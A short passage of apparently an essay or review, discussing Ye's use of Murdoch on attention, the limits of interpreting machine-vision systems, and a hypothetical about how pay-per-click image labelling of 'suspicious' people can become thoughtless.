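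This is a good use of Murdoch because it has people examine how they see by looking closely at something outside themselves. Ye admits that people may waste the chance by fixing the tool and using it as before. The claim that machine vision stays transparent is less convincing. Builders can inspect the pictures and labels a system learns from, but what it learns is much harder to interpret. Anthropic had full access to its own models, and its researchers still sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something.

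Labelling, like any other job, can also become thoughtless. Suppose a company pays a labeller to mark suspicious people in footage from Helen's lift. If he is paid by the click, he will probably mark the man who frightened her and move on. If the form also asks what the man did, the labeller may watch the clip again and see that the man did nothing suspicious.
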